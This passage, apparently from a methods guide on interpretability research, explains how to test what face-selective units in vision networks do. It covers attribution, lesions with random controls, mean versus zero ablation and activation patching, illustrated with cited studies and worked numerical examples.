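2. It compares the photograph of the athlete with the face pictures and picks the one that is most similar in the features that matter.
3. It marks the pixels in both pictures that contribute to the features they share.

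The emphasis on each feature is:

emphasis = (strength in picture 1 × weight) × (strength in picture 2 × weight) / (size of the weighted list for picture 1 × size of the weighted list for picture 2)

The size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For example, three features might have weights of 1, 2 and 0, with strengths of 3, 1 and 5 in the athlete's picture and 1, 2 and 5 in the portrait. Multiplying by the weights gives 3, 2 and 0 for the athlete and 1, 4 and 0 for the portrait. The sizes are √13 ≈ 3.6 and √17 ≈ 4.1, so the emphasis is 0.20 for the first feature and 0.54 for the second. The third feature is strong in both pictures, but its emphasis is 0 because it doesn't affect the response. If the second feature is a collar, the program will mark the collars.

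Lappe and colleagues tested the program on body-selective areas in monkeys, not on face-selective units. The program had learned only from pictures of a computer-generated monkey, but its predictions for objects still had a significant positive correlation with the responses at more than 93% of the recording sites. The marked parts of the objects often looked like body parts. For example, long, thin parts matched the monkey's arms and shoulders.

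The accuracy of the marks depends on the prediction and on the method for tracing features back to pixels. Lappe and colleagues showed examples from sites where the prediction worked well, so the examples don't indicate how often the program succeeds. Some objects excited the neurons strongly but shared no clear features with the body pictures. The program's marks become faint when the two pictures have little in common, so readers can recognize these cases.

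A researcher can also adapt token influence, a method that removes one patch at a time, which Kang and colleagues applied to sports images. The researcher would measure the unit's response after each removal instead of the network's confidence, and compare the patches whose removal changes the response with the face boxes. This avoids problems with heat maps, another common way to mark important pixels. Kang and colleagues cite findings that some heat-map methods produce convincing pictures even for networks with random weights.

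Removing one patch at a time can miss features that each activate a unit on their own. Suppose a unit responds with 1.0 if it detects a face, a shirt or both, and with 0.1 otherwise, and the face and the shirt each fill one patch. Removing either patch leaves the other, so the response stays at 1.0. Neither patch would appear to matter, although removing both would lower the response by 0.9. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, so testing every pair takes nearly a hundred times as long as testing single patches. It is quicker to remove all the patches that contain the face, then all those that contain the shirt, then both groups together.

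## Removing the unit to see what it does

The tests so far change the picture and measure the unit's response, so they can show what excites a unit but not whether the network uses that response. Suppose a unit responds with 5 to every human face and with 0 to dogs, collars, empty sports halls and everything else. It would pass all of these tests. But if all the weights that lead from it to the next layer are zero, the network would give the same answers without it. If one of those weights is instead −0.4 and leads to the score for "teapot", the unit still detects faces, but its function is to lower the teapot score, by 2 whenever the picture contains a face.

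A lesion tests function directly, because it shows which of the network's answers get worse without the unit.

### Steps and controls

1. Choose the units, for example with a localizer.
2. Measure the intact network's accuracy for each category or task.
3. Set the chosen units to zero for every picture, leave all the weights as they are, and measure the accuracy again.
4. Repeat step 3 with equally many random units from the same layers, and with units that are selective for something else.

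In this invented example, each lesion removes 200 units:

| Category | Intact network | Without face-selective units | Without scene-selective units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 80% | 45% | 79% | 74% |
| Church | 75% | 74% | 30% | 69% |

Removing the face-selective units lowers the model's accuracy on terriers by 35 percentage points. Removing any 200 units would have lowered it by about 6, so only 29 points are due to the choice of units. Terriers aren't simply easy to disrupt, because removing the scene-selective units barely affects accuracy on them. The face-selective units also don't matter for every category, since accuracy on churches hardly changes when they are removed.

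One random group could be unusual, so the researcher should draw many. If the losses for terriers average 6 points across 100 random groups, with a standard deviation of 2, a loss of 35 is far outside the normal range.

Removing random units can cause most of the performance loss seen when removing selected units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a test on language models. For each grammatical rule, the researchers replaced the values of the 1% of units most sensitive to it with an average. Performance fell by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% when they did the same to random units, so nearly three quarters of the loss did not depend on how they chose the units.

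### Lesions in a network trained without labels

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Konkle and Alvarez lesioned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's photographs without their labels. The network had no category outputs, so they froze its weights and trained one extra layer to turn its last hidden layer into scores for the 1,000 categories. The intact network ranked the correct category in its top five for 61.5% of pictures, averaged across categories.

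They then set all the face-selective units in seven layers to zero at once, without any retraining, and measured the change for every category. They did the same for units that preferred bodies, scenes or words:

| Units removed | Among the categories that lost most |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | Several dog breeds, "seat belt", "cradle" |
| Body-selective | Animals, articles of clothing |
| Scene-selective | Some places, large objects |
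| Word-selective | Insects, "padlock", "wallet", "dust jacket" |

The ten categories most affected by removing the face-selective units lost an average of 53.2 percentage points in accuracy. When the scene-selective units were removed instead, the same ten gained 2.4 points. Removing units can raise accuracy because it also lowers the scores of competing categories, which makes it easier for the right one to reach the top five. To avoid circular selection, the researchers used half of each category's 50 test pictures to find the ten categories and the other half to measure the losses.

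They also compared the lists of 1,000 losses. The correlation was −0.21 between the face and scene lesions, −0.08 between the face and word lesions, and 0.02 on average across all pairs. The lists should correlate strongly if all four lesions simply damaged the network in general, because the same categories would suffer each time. The ten worst categories lost 53 points on new pictures, so the low correlations don't mean that the losses were mostly noise. Removing the same number of random units produced no meaningful differences between categories.

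The categories that activated the face-selective units most also tended to lose most when those units were removed (r = −0.61). The correlation was still −0.54 when Prince, Konkle and Alvarez removed only the most selective 1% of each layer's units, so it doesn't depend on removing a very large number of them. A strong response is therefore a useful clue to function, but response strength leaves over 60% of the variation in the losses unexplained (1 − 0.61² ≈ 0.63).

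### What the dog breeds and seat belts imply

ImageNet has no face category, so this test can only show which other categories depend on the face-selective units. If removing them destroyed the network's ability to detect human faces, the only sign would be lower accuracy on categories like seat belts and cradles.

The losses for dog breeds show that "human-face units" is too narrow a name for the group. Some of the units probably detect features shared by human and dog heads, though fur could also explain the result. Photographs in the "seat belt" and "cradle" categories often contain people, so the network may use a face as evidence for the object. It is also possible that some units detect car seats or blankets. Clothing appears in the list for the body-selective units but not in the list for the face-selective units, which is weak evidence against most of the face-selective units detecting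 clothes.

Splitting the photographs within a category would make the result easier to interpret. Suppose the lesion lowers accuracy from 70% to 30% for cradles with a visible baby, but only from 70% to 65% for empty ones. This would mean that the units help the network recognize cradles mainly by responding to the baby. Covering the baby's face would show whether the face itself matters. Fifty test pictures of cradles are too few to split this way, so the researcher would need to collect more.

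When the lesioned network misclassifies a dog, the wrong label shows what the removed units did. If the network labels a terrier as another breed, the units helped to tell breeds apart. If it labels the terrier as a rug, they helped to detect that there was a dog.

The model may use some of the removed units to recognize dog breeds and others to recognize seat belts. To identify what one unit detects, a researcher has to remove that unit alone, and the effect may be too small to measure.

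### Networks that have to recognise people

A lesion can test face recognition directly if the network has learned to recognise faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained networks on faces, on objects or on both. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. Networks trained on both developed separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in their design required this.

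Lado and Dobs chose one of these networks, a VGG-16, because it has a distinct set of face-specific filters whose removal selectively impairs the face task. The version that Gupta and Dobs describe had to tell apart 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object.

The training task changes what "face unit" means. Consider two units with these average responses:

| | Person A | Person B | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
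| Unit 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Both units average 5 for faces and 1 for objects, giving each a face selectivity index of 0.67. Unit 1 helps to decide whether there is a face but not whose it is. Removing it could make an ImageNet network worse at recognising seat belts, but wouldn't make another network confuse A with B. Unit 2 helps to tell A from B. Training on ImageNet favours units like Unit 1 if faces help to predict its labels, while training to recognise individual people favours units like Unit 2. This may be one reason selectivity measures agreed so poorly with lesion rankings in Lado and Dobs' study.

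A selective loss on a face task still doesn't prove that the units detect faces. If each person in the training set usually has the same hairstyle across photographs, a unit that detects hair will help identify people, and removing it will impair the face task. The researcher would need to test the lesioned network on people whose hair is covered or has changed.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tested face perception in Topo-Omni, a model whose units lie on a sheet, where face-selective units form clusters. The researchers suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images and measured how well the model classified four kinds of picture. They also suppressed regions selective for bodies, scenes or objects and compared the effects on face identification. They conclude that face perception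 depends on the face-selective cluster and not on the other regions.

They also did the reverse of a lesion, pushing 15% of the face-selective units towards the values associated with "face". The model then reported a face in nearly every picture, whatever it showed. Later parts of the model therefore treat these units' activity as evidence of a face. But the same would be true of collar units if the model had learned that a collar usually means a person.

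### Removing units from a prediction of brain responses

Dipani and Ratan Murty removed category-selective units for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether these units are needed to predict activity in the brain regions that prefer the same category. For each small volume of brain tissue, they fitted weights to the units in one layer of a network:

predicted brain response = weight 1 × unit 1 + weight 2 × unit 2 + …

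They fitted the weights to four people's responses to the 485 photographs they had used to choose the layer, and tested the predictions on the other 515. They did this with all the units in the layer, with all except the category-selective ones, and with only the category-selective ones. Removing the category-selective units barely reduced accuracy, while using only those units reduced it substantially. The researchers conclude that category-selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting responses in the fusiform face area and the corresponding regions for bodies and scenes.

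This test doesn't show what the units do in the network, because it never measures the network's answers. The researcher also fits new weights after removing units, so the remaining units can compensate for the missing ones. Suppose two units always respond identically and each has a weight of 0.5. If the researcher removes one and fits the weights again, the other gets a weight of 1 and the prediction is as good as before. In an ordinary lesion, the weights stay fixed, so the next layer loses half of this input. A unit could therefore be unnecessary for predicting brain responses but important for the network's answers.

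Group size may also explain part of the result. If 300 of a layer's 10,000 units are face-selective, removing them leaves 9,700 to make the prediction, while keeping only them leaves 300. Almost any group of 300 might appear both unnecessary and insufficient. Comparing the face-selective units with the same number of randomly chosen units would show whether they contribute more or less than their number suggests.

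How the weights are fitted also matters. Prince, Konkle and Alvarez found that, with ordinary regression, units selective for any of their categories could predict the brain's category-selective regions reasonably well. Scene-selective units could predict a face region, for example, because the regression gave them negative weights. When the researchers allowed only positive weights and pushed most of them to zero, the units that matched a region's preference nearly always predicted it best. Dipani and Ratan Murty repeated their test with similar restrictions and reached the same conclusion as before, so negative weights don't explain their result.

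### Redundant units and unequal groups

Removing one unit at a time can mislead in the same way as removing one patch at a time. Suppose units A and B each output 1 in response to a face, and a later unit signals a face if the sum of their outputs is at least 1. The signal disappears only if the researcher removes both, so neither would seem to matter when removed alone. If the later unit required a sum of 2, removing either would eliminate the signal, and each would seem responsible for all of it.

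The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes Neuron Shapley, a method that accounts for such interactions by averaging a unit's contribution over the different orders in which units could be added to the network. In the redundant case, A contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if B is already there, so each unit averages 0.5. When the signal needs both units, these contributions are reversed, but the average is still 0.5. The score divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't show whether the units duplicate or depend on each other. The individual lesions do show that, so a researcher should report their results along with the score.

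Testing every combination of units is impossible in practice, because even 100 units have about 10³⁰ subsets. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) defines a probability distribution over the subsets. A subset gets a high probability if the network still performs the task with only those units intact. A unit is important if it is present in most of the probable subsets.

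Removing a larger group of units usually causes a larger loss, but not in proportion. Suppose the network scores the right category 3 points above the next one, and each removed unit lowers that lead by 0.1. Removing 20 units changes no answer, but removing 40 makes the answer wrong. If a network has 40 face-selective units and 20 body-selective ones, the face-selective units would look essential and the body-selective ones useless, although each unit contributes the same amount. Prince, Konkle and Alvarez found very few body-selective units in their network, so the losses from their four lesions are hard to compare. Comparing each lesion with the removal of a random group of the same size is still fair. A researcher can also remove equal numbers of units from each group in several steps, such as 10, 20 and 40, and report the loss at every step.

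A random group of the same size can still be a poor comparison if its units are mostly inactive. If 200 face-selective units have an average response of 2.0 and 200 random ones average 0.5, lesioning the face-selective units removes four times as much activity. Choosing random units with similar average responses avoids this.

### Why zero may be the wrong value

Setting a unit to zero seems to remove its information and nothing else. But as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out in a study of language models, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the rest of the network. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a component's output into two parts:

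output = average output + difference from the average

Setting a unit's output to zero removes both its average and its variation from one input to the next. Replacing the output with its average, called mean ablation, removes only the variation.

Suppose a unit averages 4 across all pictures and responds with 4 to cups and 6 to dogs. The next unit multiplies this by 0.5, subtracts 1.5 and replaces negative values with zero:

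| | Cup | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unit set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Unit set to its average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting the unit's output to zero removes a signal for cups as well as dogs, so the unit seems to matter for both. But replacing the output with its average changes only the response to dogs. Zeroing affects cups because the next layer's weights adjusted to the unit's usual output during training, even though that output carries no particular information about cups.

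The choice matters most for units whose average is far from zero. In the study of grammatical rules, the losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher for most of the language models, whose average values were close to zero. The correlation was only 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages often differed clearly from zero. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that zero-ablation exaggerates how much these networks depend on the content of registers, which are extra positions that some vision transformers have in addition to the image patches.

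Many units in AlexNet and VGG-16 often output zero, their minimum, so zero is a normal value for any one of them. But setting every face-selective unit in seven layers to zero at once can produce a combination of values that no photograph would cause. Some of the drop in performance may come from this unusual state, though lesioning random units should reveal much of that effect.

Replacing a unit's value with its average can give it a value it never takes. If a unit responds with 10 to half the pictures and 0 to the rest, its average is 5. For a face-selective unit, an average over pictures without faces is better than one over portraits, which would leave the signal for a face switched on in every picture. Resampling instead uses the unit's value from a different picture. Each value is then one the unit really takes, although the values of several units may not normally occur together.

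A result is less likely to be an artefact if it stays the same when the unit's activation is replaced with different values. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tried zero, the average activation and activations from matched alternative inputs as replacements in one language model. With all three, removing the neurons most important for one type of task harmed that type more than removing neurons important for other types did. A similar comparison would be easy to run on face-selective units.

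### Copying a response from one picture to another

Activation patching replaces a unit's value for one picture with its value for a second, carefully chosen picture. Researchers can apply it to whole layers or individual neurons, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

To test whether face-selective units help a network recognise seat belts, a researcher could take a photograph of a driver and make a copy with the face covered. The network processes both versions. It then processes the covered version again, but with the face-selective units set to the values they had for the original. The share of the effect that these units restore is:

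share restored = (patched − covered) / (original − covered)

Each term is the lead of "seat belt" over the next-best category. If the lead is 4.0 for the original image, 1.0 with the face covered and 2.5 after patching, the units restore (2.5 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 50% of what the face contributed. Patching the same number of random units serves as a control. Repeating the test with the collar covered instead of the face would show whether these units also pass on information about clothing.

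*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of calculation on models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers added enough noise to all the visual input to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one component of the model at a time. This can reveal which components carry visual information, but the noise destroys faces, clothes and background together, so covering only the face is a better test of whether a unit labelled as a face detector responds to faces.

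Patching can miss a function for some of the same reasons that a lesion can. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that several circuits may perform the same function, and that a value copied from one picture may not fit the network's state when it processes another. It recommends combining patching with lesions, new test inputs and control patches that use unrelated values.

A value's position in the image can also mislead researchers about what it represents. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a vision transformer had to count the objects in simple images. The researchers copied the values at the second object's position from a two-object image into the run for a one-object image. This changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, they took an object that appeared in both images and copied its values from the one-object image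 to the two-object image. The answer changed from 2 to 1 although the object was the same, so its position evidently held information about the rest of the image by that stage. Likewise, the values a researcher patches at a driver's face in a middle layer may carry information about the seat belt.
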